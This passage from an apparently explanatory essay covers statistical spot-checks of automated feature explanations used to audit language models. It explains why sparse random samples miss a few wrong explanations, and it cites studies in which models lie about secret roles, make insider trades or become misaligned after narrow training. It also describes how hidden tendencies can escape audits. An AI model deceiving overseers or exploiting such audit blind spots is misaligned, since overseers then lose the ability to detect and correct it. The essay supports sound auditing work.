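| 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 16,384 | 296 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 5.2 million | 299 | 0.006% |

A random check of 300 explanations can be informative even if it covers very little of the dictionary, because each draw has the same chance of hitting a wrong explanation whether 1% of a thousand are wrong or 1% of five million. The length of the list matters only because checked explanations are not drawn again, which changes the mix of those that remain, and 300 draws barely change the mix of a long list.

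The same holds for estimates with a margin. Bardenet and Maillard explain that Hoeffding's inequality remains valid for sampling without replacement, and that Robert Serfling improved it in 1974 by dividing n in the exponent by 1 − (n − 1)/N. For 300 checks out of 16,384, this factor is 0.98. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses the same factor for sampled audits of a machine-learning model's errors and finds that its effect disappears when N is large. The factor helps when the sample is a large part of the list. George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, turns Serfling's result into a formula for sample size, with a refinement for samples of more than half the list. For a dictionary of 16,384, her formula reduces the number of checks from 18,445 to about 8,700 for a margin of one point, but only from 738 to 707 for a margin of five points.

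Industrial plans use larger samples for larger batches mainly so that good batches are less likely to fail. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is designed to give a 90% chance of rejecting batches in which 10% or more of the items are defective. The first sample is 34 items for batches of 401 to 10,000 and 52 for batches above 100,000. The plan for the largest batches allows up to six defects in total, instead of three. The plan with the 34-item first sample would keep the risk of accepting a batch with 10% defective items below 10% for a batch of any size.

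A fixed sample size therefore gives the same protection against a given error rate in any long list. It gives less protection against a given number of wrong explanations as the list grows, since ten wrong explanations are a much smaller share of five million than of a thousand.

### Errors that come in groups

Mistakes in explanations are unlikely to be spread evenly. An explainer may misread every feature that responds to computer code, or a software fault may scramble the explanations for one layer. The formulas still hold when mistakes share a cause like this, because they rely on the checked explanations being chosen at random and don't require the mistakes to be independent of one another.

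The guarantee from a simple random sample of a fixed list doesn't depend on where the wrong explanations are in the list or why they are wrong. Each explanation is already right or wrong before the check, and chance only determines which ones the computer picks. The hypergeometric formula therefore uses only N, m and n. Dodge and Romig made the same point about factories when they wrote that inspectors could safely use their tables whether or not production was under good control.

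Grouping does matter if people sample groups instead of single explanations. They might do this, for example, to avoid loading a separate sparse autoencoder for every layer. Suppose that every explanation in one of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's 64 layers is wrong and all the others are right, for an error rate of 1.6%. A simple random sample of 300 explanations from the whole list would miss the bad layer only 0.9% of the time. If a team instead picked ten layers at random and checked all 800,000 or so explanations in them, it would miss the bad layer 84% of the time.

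Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. When checkers take b explanations from each group, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)·ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two explanations in the same group. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the Qwen example ρ is 1, because explanations in the same layer are either all right or all wrong. The design effect then equals b, and the ten layers are worth only ten independent checks.

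Even a weaker correlation loosens the bound. If the team checked 30 explanations in each of ten layers and ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 2.45, and the 300 checks would be equivalent to about 122 independent ones. A clean result would then support an upper bound of about 2.4% instead of 1%. This bound is approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean sample. The team would also have to assume a value for ρ, because a clean sample has no errors from which to estimate it. Drawing explanations individually from the whole list avoids the problem and is usually easy when they are stored in a database.

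Some teams examine only the layer they study. A random sample from that layer supports a valid bound for it, but no formula extends the bound to other layers.

### What 95% confidence does not mean

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen explanations and find no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that more than 99% of all the explanations are right. The 95% means that this checking procedure would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time if it were repeated on new random samples.

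It is also not the probability that a dictionary that passed is good. If every dictionary that reached the checkers had an error rate of exactly 1%, about 5% of them would pass, and every pass would be a mistake. Dodge and Romig did not need this probability because they used the number of defects to decide whether to accept or inspect further, not to estimate quality.

People also misread the upper bound as a best guess. A sample of 300 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of just under 1%, but it fits a rate of 0.1% much better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using a 95% bound to be cautious can backfire when the bound is used in further calculations. For example, a laboratory choosing between two explainers might check 300 explanations from one and 3,000 from the other and find no errors. The bounds would be 1% and 0.1%. If the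 laboratory treated these as the actual error rates, the second explainer would look ten times better only because more of its explanations had been checked.

The bound also applies only to the population as a whole, so a claim about a subgroup needs a sample from that subgroup. Suppose that 50 of the 16,384 explanations mention deception. If all 50 were wrong and the rest were right, the overall error rate would be only about 0.3%, so an auditor who reads only those 50 can't assume that 99% of them are right.

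### Second samples and sequential checks

The plans described so far fix the number of checks in advance. Fewer checks are often enough to show that a dictionary is very good or very bad, so a plan that allows stopping early can save work.

In double sampling, checkers draw a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspection, compares two plans for batches of 1,000. In the single plan, inspectors check 134 items and accept the batch if at most three are defective. In the double plan, they first check 88 items, accept the batch if at most one is defective, and reject it if four or more are. Otherwise they check another 88 and accept the batch if the two samples contain at most four defective items in total. Both plans accept a batch with 5% defective items about 8% of the time, and the double plan accepts good batches slightly more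 often. When 1% of the items are defective, the double plan needs about 106 inspections on average instead of 134. Dodge and Romig put the usual reduction in inspections at more than 10%, and at as much as 50% in favourable cases. They found that in factories, the interruption and extra handling often cancelled out the benefit. For explanations on a screen, a second draw adds very little overhead if the same checkers are still available.

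The team has to set the rules for the second sample before it sees the first. Suppose the checkers plan to pass the dictionary if they find no wrong explanations in 299 checks. They find one and decide to continue to 473 checks in total, the correct number for a single plan that allows one. If they pass the dictionary when they find no more, the true miss risk at an error rate of 1% is 7.6%, not 5%, because the dictionary has had two chances to pass. A proper double plan makes up for this with a larger first sample. The checkers could begin with 350 and pass the dictionary if none are wrong. If exactly one is wrong, they could check another 164 and pass the dictionary if those are all right. The total miss risk is just under 5%.

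Sequential sampling allows a decision after every check. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that compares how likely the results so far would be under two error rates, one good and one bad. With rates of 0.2% and 1%, the dictionary could pass as soon as the results were 20 times as likely under 0.2% as under 1%. Any series of results that leads to a pass is then at most one-twentieth as likely under 1% as under 0.2%, so the risk of missing a 1% error rate cannot exceed one in 20. The dictionary could fail once the results were 14 times as likely under 1% as under 0.2%.

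In this example, a dictionary passes after 373 checks if the checkers find no errors, and each wrong explanation they find adds about 200 checks. A dictionary with a 0.2% error rate would need about 570 checks on average and would fail about 4% of the time, compared with 7% under the fixed plan of 773 checks. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with equally low error risks needs fewer observations on average at either of the two rates.

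The proof does not cover error rates between the two being tested. If 0.5% of the explanations are wrong, the results favour neither rate for long, and a sequential check can take more checks than the fixed plan. A team can limit the number of checks by setting a maximum beforehand and failing any dictionary that reaches it without a decision. This rule cannot increase the miss risk.

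## Why do a few wrong explanations usually escape the sample?

A random sample of 3,000 explanations is large enough for most rate claims, since finding no errors in it rules out an error rate of 0.1%. The existence claim, that no important explanation is wrong, is much harder to support because it depends on the number of wrong explanations, m. When m is small, a sample of any practical size will probably contain none of them.

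### The chance of missing every error

Suppose people check n explanations, drawn at random from a list of N that contains m wrong ones. The sample covers a share n/N of the list, so any one wrong explanation escapes it with probability 1 − n/N. All m of them escape with a probability of about

(1 − n/N)ᵐ.

The exact hypergeometric value is slightly lower, because each wrong explanation outside the sample leaves one place fewer there for the others. To keep the miss risk at δ, the checkers set the approximate expression equal to δ and solve for n:

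n ≈ N·(1 − δ^(1/m)).

In a dictionary of a million explanations, 3,000 checks cover 0.3% of the entries. If ten explanations are wrong, the sample misses all ten with probability 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of errors.

| Wrong explanations in a list of 1,000,000 | Chance that 3,000 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
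|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 59% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 299 |

The last two rows match the earlier results for error rates of 0.1% and 1%. As in the rule of three, a 95% chance of catching an error requires the sample to contain about 3 errors on average, unless m is very small. With ten errors in a million explanations, a sample of 3,000 contains an average of 0.03. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a different problem, checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In that setting, no method can detect a mismatch when the number of labelled examples times the model's error rate is below about 1. For spot-checks, using earlier results to choose which explanations to check next does not avoid the limit unless the checkers have some clue about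 where the errors are.

The length of the list, N, hardly matters for estimating an error rate, but it matters a great deal for catching a few errors. For a fixed number of errors, the number of checks needed for a given chance of catching at least one grows in proportion to N. If ten explanations are wrong, 3,000 checks have an 87% chance of catching at least one in a dictionary of 16,384 features, a 3% chance in a dictionary of a million, and a 0.6% chance among the 5.2 million features of the Qwen model.

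*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tampering with a model's files. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of compressed weights. The number of blocks to check grows as N/m, where N is the total number of blocks and m is the number altered. If only one block is altered, this approaches the whole file. The paper recommends recomputing the entire file where feasible. A computer can do that, but people cannot check five million explanations.

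### Nuclear inspectors use the same formula

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted material. Its inspectors often measure a random sample of containers and compare the results with the operator's records. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives the sample size as N·(1 − δ^(1/m)), in different notation. In one example, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium in each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter who emptied whole containers would have to empty 75, so m is 75 and the inspectors need to check 470 containers.

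The inspectors can work out m because a diverter needs a certain amount of material. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the agency's aim as finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Auditors of a language model have no comparable minimum. As far as anyone knows, one misdescribed feature could hide something important, and for m = 1 the formula requires checking 95% of the list.

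The manual also considers a diverter who spreads the theft over several groups of containers. Its example has seven groups, each with its own sample, and three ways of dividing the 1,500 kg among them. The inspectors can easily miss the theft in any one group, but the chance of missing it in all of them is between 4.3% and 4.9%, within the 5% limit. The same holds for wrong explanations spread over several layers if people check the same share of every layer.

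The agency also uses detection probabilities below 95%. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the common low, medium and high levels. A modest chance of being caught may deter someone from diverting nuclear material, but it does not prevent errors by an automated explainer. Even a 20% chance of finding at least one of ten errors in a million explanations would require about 22,000 checks.

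### How much a clean sample should change one's mind

After a dictionary passes, an auditor wants to know the probability that it is good, which the miss risk alone does not give. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the predictive value of a pass. They had AI-written summaries and reports in mind, where a reviewer checks a few claims and must decide whether to trust the whole document.

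Their model has two possibilities. A good document contains no false claims and always passes, while a bad one contains m false claims among N and passes if none of them is in the sample of n. If g is the probability, before the check, that the document is good, and q is the chance that a bad one passes, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value of a pass = g / (g + (1 − g)·q), where q = C(N − m, n)/C(N, n).

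Bańka and Chudziak prove that this value can only fall or stay the same as N grows while m and n stay fixed. The proof writes q as a product of n factors, one for each check:

q = (1 − m/N) · (1 − m/(N − 1)) · … · (1 − m/(N − n + 1)).

Every factor increases with N, so q does too, which lowers the predictive value. A bad document with fewer than n true claims cannot pass, so in that case q starts at zero and can only rise. A writer can therefore make a flawed document more likely to pass by padding it with true claims, and passing is then weaker evidence that the document is good.

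A simulation illustrates this with artificial documents assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of factual claims labelled by whether the evidence supports them. Each setting had 1,000 good and 1,000 bad documents, so g, the share of good documents, was 50%. Each document was spot-checked 20 times. On FEVEROUS, with two unsupported claims in each bad document and five claims checked, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of bad documents that passed from 22% to 88%. The predictive value fell from 82% to 53%. FEVER gave nearly identical figures. When unsupported claims instead stayed at 20% of all claims as the documents grew, the predictive value fell only from 82% to 76%.

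These experiments add little to the proof. The labels were known and the draws were random, so the results could differ from the formula only by chance. The experiments do not show how often real AI-written documents contain a few serious errors, or how well people would recognise those errors.

Any large dictionary will contain ordinary mistakes, so to apply the formula to one, we can call it "good" if no important explanation is wrong. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a dictionary of a million explanations has no important errors or exactly ten. If 3,000 checks find no important errors, the probability that the dictionary is good rises from 50% to 50.8%. For a dictionary of 16,384 explanations, the same result would raise it to 88%.

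The probability the auditor should require depends on the benefit V of accepting a good document and the loss L from accepting a bad one. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a document is worthwhile only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the auditor needs 99%. Starting from even odds, reaching 99% would take about 368,000 checks of the million explanations.

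### An older version of the problem in software testing

Engineers met this difficulty decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

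Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, if an observer has no other information, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. Someone who tests for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million must have essentially believed this before the test began. Likewise, the auditor whose confidence rose from 50% to 50.8% had almost all of it before the audit.

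According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 (2010) also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, as shown by long use of many copies. A dictionary could likewise be free of important errors even though no sample of practical size could demonstrate it.

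The parallel with software testing is imperfect in two ways. A list of explanations is finite, so checking all of it would show whether any are wrong, whereas software testing has no natural end. Also, a software fault that almost never occurs in use does little harm on average, but a wrong explanation that is one in a million can still mislead an auditor every time the audit depends on it.

### What if a dangerous tendency involves many features?

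The argument so far assumes that only a few explanations are wrong in a way that matters, but a tendency to deceive might involve hundreds of features. If the explanations of 300 such features were wrong, checking 3,000 explanations out of a million would catch at least one of them 59% of the time, and checking 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. Having more features involved also makes it more likely that the explainer describes one of them correctly, so that an auditor finds it by an ordinary search. This second advantage shrinks if the explainer gets them all wrong for the same reason.

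Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour can involve many features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied four models that became broadly misaligned after further training on narrow sets of harmful examples. Between 7% and 27% of features changed their average activity, which would be at least 70,000 features in a dictionary of a million. But that figure includes changes after harmless training, and a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the change. The researchers selected only about 30 features per model as candidates for controlling the behaviour. If 30 features were relevant and all their explanations were wrong, checking 3,000 explanations out of a million would catch at least one 9% of the time. The number of relevant features could also be quite different for a hidden aim that arose another way.

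Even if m is large, the reply works only if each error is visible on its own. A tendency could arise from a combination of features whose individual explanations are all correct, and then even checking the entire list would find no wrong explanation. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) explains that later layers can make the effects of features reinforce, suppress or depend on one another, so their joint effect need not be the sum of their separate effects. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when someone takes a little material from each of many containers. A simple check of each container would find nothing wrong, so the method in the IAEA manual uses more precise measurements and compares totals.

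DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, report results that fit this worry. All 38 language models they tested lied at least once in a game where lying about their secret role helped them win. In a Gemma model, most features with labels about deception stayed inactive during most of the lies. In a separate test on insider trading, the features that best distinguished making the trade from refusing had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "securities market regulation". Those labels may well be accurate, and a checker would have had no reason to mark them as wrong.

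The evidence is weak, however. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran 2 to 30 trials per model in the game. In the trading test, the responses came from a model with 70 billion parameters, but the labelled features came from one with 8 billion. A feature can also distinguish two kinds of response without causing either.

The reply also assumes that a checker who finds an important error will recognise its importance. The IAEA glossary separates two steps for nuclear material: the sample has to include a defective item, and the measurement has to identify it as defective. Checking explanations may require a third step, recognising that the error is important. Suppose that 2% of the million explanations are wrong for ordinary reasons. A sample of 3,000 will then contain about 60 ordinary errors and, on average, 0.9 of the 300 important ones. If checkers recognise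 the importance of only one in five important errors, the chance of catching one falls from 59% to about 16%.

The significance of a feature can be hard to see, even for people who know that it matters. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a way to make a model resist prompts designed to get round its safety training. The paper examines the features this method selected in a Llama model and reports that interpreting single features as explanations of behaviour was still "quite challenging". A checker who finds such a feature in a random sample has even less information. A team can reduce this problem by investigating every wrong explanation it finds, for example by suppressing the feature and watching what changes. Sixty investigations are feasible, though each would have to include the situations in which the dangerous behaviour appears.

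### What if explanations are only one line of evidence?

Auditors would rarely rely on explanations alone. They can also test the model's behavior and monitor it in use, so a low error rate might be all they need from the explanations. This is reasonable if important features are no more likely than others to have wrong explanations. With an error rate below 0.1%, the chance that any of ten typical features has a wrong explanation is below 1%. An auditor could then search the explanations with some confidence, although the sample would probably have missed all ten errors if they existed.

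Important features may not be typical. Those behind a rare, hidden behaviour are probably seldom active on ordinary text, so their explanations may be wrong more often than explanations overall. The miss formula gives a more pessimistic result because it holds whichever explanations are wrong.

Combining safeguards also works less well when they fail for the same reasons. Butler and Finelli discuss a system that runs three separately written versions of a program and follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than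 others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Similarly, a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances could escape both the behavioural tests and the explainer.

A weak check adds little even when independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Suppose behavioural tests and other evidence have already convinced an auditor that a dictionary of a million explanations has a 90% chance of containing no important errors and a 10% chance of containing ten. Finding no important errors in a sample of 3,000 raises the 90% to only 90.3%.

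## Is it better to check the most suspicious or most important explanations first?

A simple random sample gives every explanation the same chance of being checked, although people often have clues about which ones are wrong or would do the most harm if they were. For example, an automated judge may have given some explanations low scores, and some describe features that seem connected with deception. Checkers can favour these explanations and still reach a valid result for the whole list, as long as every explanation has a known chance of being picked and the calculation corrects for the differences. Whether this helps depends on the aim, because a sampling plan that estimates the error rate better can be worse at ruling out hidden errors.

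### Sampling some parts of the list more heavily

In stratified sampling, a team divides the list into parts, called strata, before the check and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of the list, and checkers find an error rate of p̂ₕ in its sample, the estimate for the whole list is

p̂ = W₁·p̂₁ + W₂·p̂₂ + …

The weights correct for uneven sampling. The variance of the estimate is approximately

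W₁²·p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²·p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

where pₕ is the true error rate in a stratum and nₕ is the number of checks there. Under proportional allocation, checkers examine the same fraction of every stratum. Under Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934, nₕ is proportional to Wₕ·√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). This gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of checks, and it sends more of them to strata that are large or have error rates closer to 50%.

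Suppose a team sorts 100,000 explanations by automated score and can afford 1,000 checks.

| Score | Explanations | True error rate | Checks, proportional | Checks, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 30% | 100 | 298 |
| Middle | 30,000 | 5% | 300 | 426 |
| High | 60,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 276 |

The overall error rate is 4.8%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would estimate it with a standard error of 0.68 percentage points. Proportional allocation lowers the standard error to 0.62 points, and Neyman allocation lowers it to 0.49. A simple random sample would need about 1,940 checks to match Neyman allocation.

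Neyman's formula requires the error rates that the team is trying to learn, but a rough guess is usually enough. Splitting the 1,000 checks equally among the three strata would do almost as well as the ideal split. Focusing too heavily on the explanations most likely to be wrong does more harm. With 800 checks on the low scores, 150 on the middle and 50 on the high, the standard error would be 0.82, worse than without strata, because the team would learn too little about the 60,000 explanations with high scores.

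Uneven sampling also weakens the bound on the number of errors when checkers find none. In the worst case, all the remaining errors are in the stratum they sampled most thinly. Under the Neyman plan, they check one in 217 of the high-scoring explanations, so the bound would be about 650 wrong explanations. With proportional allocation or a simple random sample, they check one in 100 everywhere, and the bound would be only about 300.

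When the samples do contain errors, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) give a simple valid bound in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They divide the miss risk among the strata, compute an upper bound for each stratum, and add up the bounds using the weights Wₕ.

### Which strata suit explanations

The team needs to assign each explanation to a stratum before the check. Automated scores are available for the whole list, and grouping by score works well if wrong explanations tend to score low. If they don't, sampling each stratum in proportion to its size still gives a valid estimate, about as precise as one from a simple random sample.

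The team can also easily look up how often a feature is active, and explanations of rarely active features may be wrong more often. Putting untestable features in a separate stratum prevents the team from dropping them unnoticed.

Using layers as strata helps when errors come in groups, for example when every explanation in one of the Qwen model's 64 layers is wrong. Checking five explanations in each layer, or 320 in all, is certain to include the bad layer, which a simple random sample can miss. *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) similarly stratified its records by origin. It sampled 1,000 of 19,405 records from two bibliographic databases so that a person could check how well an automated screen had picked out relevant papers.

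Stratifying explanations by apparent relevance to safety allows a separate claim about the ones an auditor will read. If only 50 explanations mention deception, people can check them all. But the strata then depend on the explanations being tested, so a deception feature that the explainer wrongly described as polite phrases in business letters would be placed among the ordinary ones. Stratifying by something other than the explanation would avoid this, such as whether the feature is active in conversations where the model deceives someone.

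Separate claims about many strata require a lot of checking. To rule out a 1% error rate in each of the 64 layers, checkers would need to make 299 checks per layer without finding an error, or more than 19,000 checks in total.

### Sampling in proportion to importance

Financial auditors have long checked items of unequal importance, since one wrong invoice for a million dollars matters more than many wrong invoices for ten dollars. They often use monetary unit sampling, which HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a page from an auditing program's manual, describes as a way to estimate the total misstatement in an account. In effect, auditors draw dollars at random and check the invoice each dollar belongs to, so an invoice for 10,000 dollars is 100 times as likely to be checked as one for 100 dollars.

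Election auditors use a more general version, in which the chance of drawing an item is proportional to the largest error it could contain. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), financial auditors commonly use an item's reported dollar value as this maximum. In both fields, most items contain little or no error, but a few can contain large ones.

A team could give each explanation i an importance aᵢ, such as the number of tokens on which its feature is active, and draw it with probability aᵢ/A, where A is the total. The chance that a draw is wrong is then

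w = (sum of aᵢ over the wrong explanations) / A,

which is the importance-weighted error rate. The rule of three applies to w just as it does to p. After 300 draws without an error, the checkers can state with 95% confidence that wrong explanations account for less than 1% of the total importance. If importance is measured by activity, someone who picks a random activation and looks up its feature will find a wrong explanation less than 1% of the time. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* similarly instructs auditors to calculate an upper limit on misstatement even when they have found no errors.

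The bound does not limit the number of wrong explanations. A feature with a millionth of the total importance has a 0.03% chance of appearing in 300 draws, and a feature with zero importance cannot appear. According to HighBond, the method works best when an account has no zero-value items and when overstatements are more likely than understatements. Auditors seldom draw an understated invoice because its recorded value is low, and checkers will likewise seldom draw a feature whose importance the team has underestimated. So activity is a poor measure of importance in a search for hidden behaviour, which may involve features that are rarely active.

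Auditors can also use predictions of where the errors are, which may come from an AI system. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) uses such predictions while bounding the misstated share of an account's money. Good predictions save many checks. The method learns to ignore predictions that are unrelated to the errors, so bad predictions need not invalidate the bound.

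A mixed plan gives some protection against badly chosen weights. Each draw has a 50% chance of picking an explanation in proportion to importance and a 50% chance of picking uniformly from the whole list. If 600 such draws contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the average of the importance-weighted error rate w and the unweighted error rate p is below 0.5%, and therefore that both rates are below 1%.

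### Checking every flagged explanation

Suppose an automated filter flags 5,000 explanations in a dictionary of a million for human review, because they have low scores or seem relevant to safety. The strongest targeted design is to check all 5,000, plus a random sample of 3,000 from the other 995,000. The flagged part contributes no sampling error, and the team can correct every mistake found there. If the checkers find no errors in the random sample, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 990 of the unflagged explanations are wrong.

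Checking a simple random sample of 8,000 would take the same amount of work, and if the sample contained no errors, at most about 370 wrong explanations could remain in the whole dictionary. The 5,000 checks of flagged explanations are therefore worthwhile only for the errors they uncover. If 2,000 of the flagged explanations are wrong, the team can correct them all, whereas the random sample would contain only about 16 of them.

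Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study this kind of design for searches that select documents for human review, as in lawsuits and reviews of medical research. They focus on the relevant documents that the search misses. In a dictionary, these correspond to the wrong explanations that the filter fails to flag.

They first prove that checking only the flagged explanations cannot give a useful bound on errors in the unflagged ones. The proof compares the real dictionary with one that has the same flagged part but in which every unflagged explanation is wrong. A team that checks only flagged explanations sees the same results for both dictionaries, so it must report the same bound. For the team's method to be valid for the second dictionary, that bound must allow for every unflagged explanation being wrong.

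This holds even if all 5,000 flagged explanations turn out to be right. Inferring that the unflagged ones, which looked less suspicious, are at least as good assumes that the filter ranks explanations correctly, and checking only the flagged ones cannot test this assumption.

### How many unflagged explanations must people check?

Some of the checks must therefore go to the unflagged part, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove how many are unavoidable. Let N₀ be the number of unflagged explanations. An audit is meant to show that fewer than m of them are wrong, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

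- If m or more are wrong, it passes the dictionary with probability at most δ.
- If none are wrong, it passes the dictionary with probability at least 1 − β.

When none are wrong, any such audit must check an average of at least

(1 − β − δ)·N₀/m

unflagged explanations. This remains true if the audit also checks the whole flagged part and uses each result to decide what to check next.

The proof starts with a dictionary whose unflagged explanations are all correct. The audit opens some number T of them and passes the dictionary with probability at least 1 − β. Now suppose that m of the N₀ unflagged explanations, chosen at random, were wrong. Each one the audit opens has an m/N₀ chance of being wrong, so the chance of opening at least one wrong explanation is at most m·T/N₀. If the audit opens none of them, it gets the same results as before and reaches the same decision. The chance of mistakenly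 passing the dictionary is therefore at least (1 − β) minus the average of m·T/N₀. This chance may not exceed δ, and rearranging gives the formula.

For 995,000 unflagged explanations, m = 10, and both risks at 5%, the minimum is about 90,000 checks. A plain random sample needs about 258,000, by the formula for missing every error. A better-designed audit might therefore save up to about two thirds of the checks, but it could not cut them to a few thousand.

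An auditor could do fewer checks by assuming that the errors are in particular places, such as among explanations with middling scores, but the guarantee would then hold only if the assumption were true. The theorem covers audits that must be valid wherever the errors are, and the limit applies to them whatever the order of the checks.

Leaving out the flagged part substantially reduces the number of random checks needed only if that part is large. In an example from the same paper, the filter flags 30% of the list, and 300 checks of the rest give the same bound as about 431 checks of the whole list. Flagging 80% would reduce the number of checks by 80%, but when a filter flags 5,000 out of a million, the reduction is only half a percent.

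### Missed errors and recall

A filter can miss only a few errors and still fail to catch most of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari distinguish between missed mass, the unflagged errors as a share of the whole list, and recall, the share of all errors that the filter flags. If 1% of a list is wrong and an audit shows the missed mass is at most 0.5%, the filter may still have missed half of the errors.

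In the design with 5,000 flagged explanations, the missed mass is at most about 0.1%. If the checkers find 2,000 errors among the flagged explanations, recall is at least 2,000/(2,000 + 990), or 67%. If they find only 100, the guaranteed recall is 9%, even though the random sample and the bound on the missed mass are the same.

When the flagged part is too large to check in full, people can sample both it and the unflagged part. In the paper's example, the filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers check 300 unflagged sentences and find none relevant, so the filter missed at most 853 relevant ones. They also check 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, which implies at least 4,983 in the flagged part. Recall is therefore at least 85.3%. Each bound has a 2.5% risk of being wrong, so the combined confidence is 95%. A single relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the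 limit on missed sentences from 853 to 1,287.

The paper also shows how to decide how much to flag. Its example compares three filters that flag 15%, 30% and 38% of a list. For each one, reviewers check 300 unflagged items and find nothing. After a correction for testing three filters at once, the bounds on missed mass are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84%. A team that wants a bound of at most 1% would choose the filter that flags 30%, because it meets that target with the least review. The team must define all three filters before it sees the results.

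### A stratified audit of database queries

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) carried out a small audit of this kind. They studied 508 test questions for text-to-SQL systems, which turn ordinary questions into database queries. Each question comes with a reference query that is supposed to return the right answer, but some of these queries are faulty. One looks for a student named "timmothy" in a database that stores the name as "Timmothy", so it finds nobody.

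A strict automatic test rejected at least one model's answer on 203 questions. An AI reviewer looked at these questions and flagged 73 as probably having a faulty reference query. Two database engineers then checked all 73, along with random samples from the other two groups, without knowing which group each question came from. They had to run each query instead of only reading it.

| Group | Questions | Checked | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in the group |
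|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 (54.8%) | 40 |
| Examined but not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 (20.0%) | 26 |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 23 |

The weighted estimate is that 17.5% of the reference queries are faulty, with an interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. Without the weights, the estimate would have been 51 out of 153, or 33%, because the engineers checked so many flagged questions. By these estimates, the AI reviewer flagged fewer than half of the faulty queries.

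Three quarters of the variance came from the group that the AI reviewer had never examined. This group had the lowest error rate, but it was the largest, and its rate was estimated from 40 checks, which were compatible with a rate from 1.6% to 20.4%. If the only aim had been to estimate the overall rate, Neyman allocation would have assigned about 33 of the 153 checks to the flagged group, 47 to the examined group and 73 to the group never examined, lowering the standard error from 2.7 to about 2.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to test the flags, so they sensibly checked every flagged question.

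The engineers agreed more often with the AI reviewer's stronger flags. The reviewer had made two separate passes. When both passes called a query faulty and neither marked it as borderline, the engineers agreed 91% of the time. When both called it faulty but at least one marked it as borderline, they agreed 28% of the time. They agreed with 10% of the ten flags that came only from a third pass to settle disagreements. A team checking explanations could use similar levels of certainty as strata.

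The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. The engineers worked in the same laboratory as the researchers, and the project lead settled disagreements between the engineers. The researchers also did not decide to calculate the overall rate until they had seen the results. But they planned the main comparison in advance, and each engineer's judgments alone showed a clearly higher error rate in the flagged group.

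### Review that removes errors instead of estimating them

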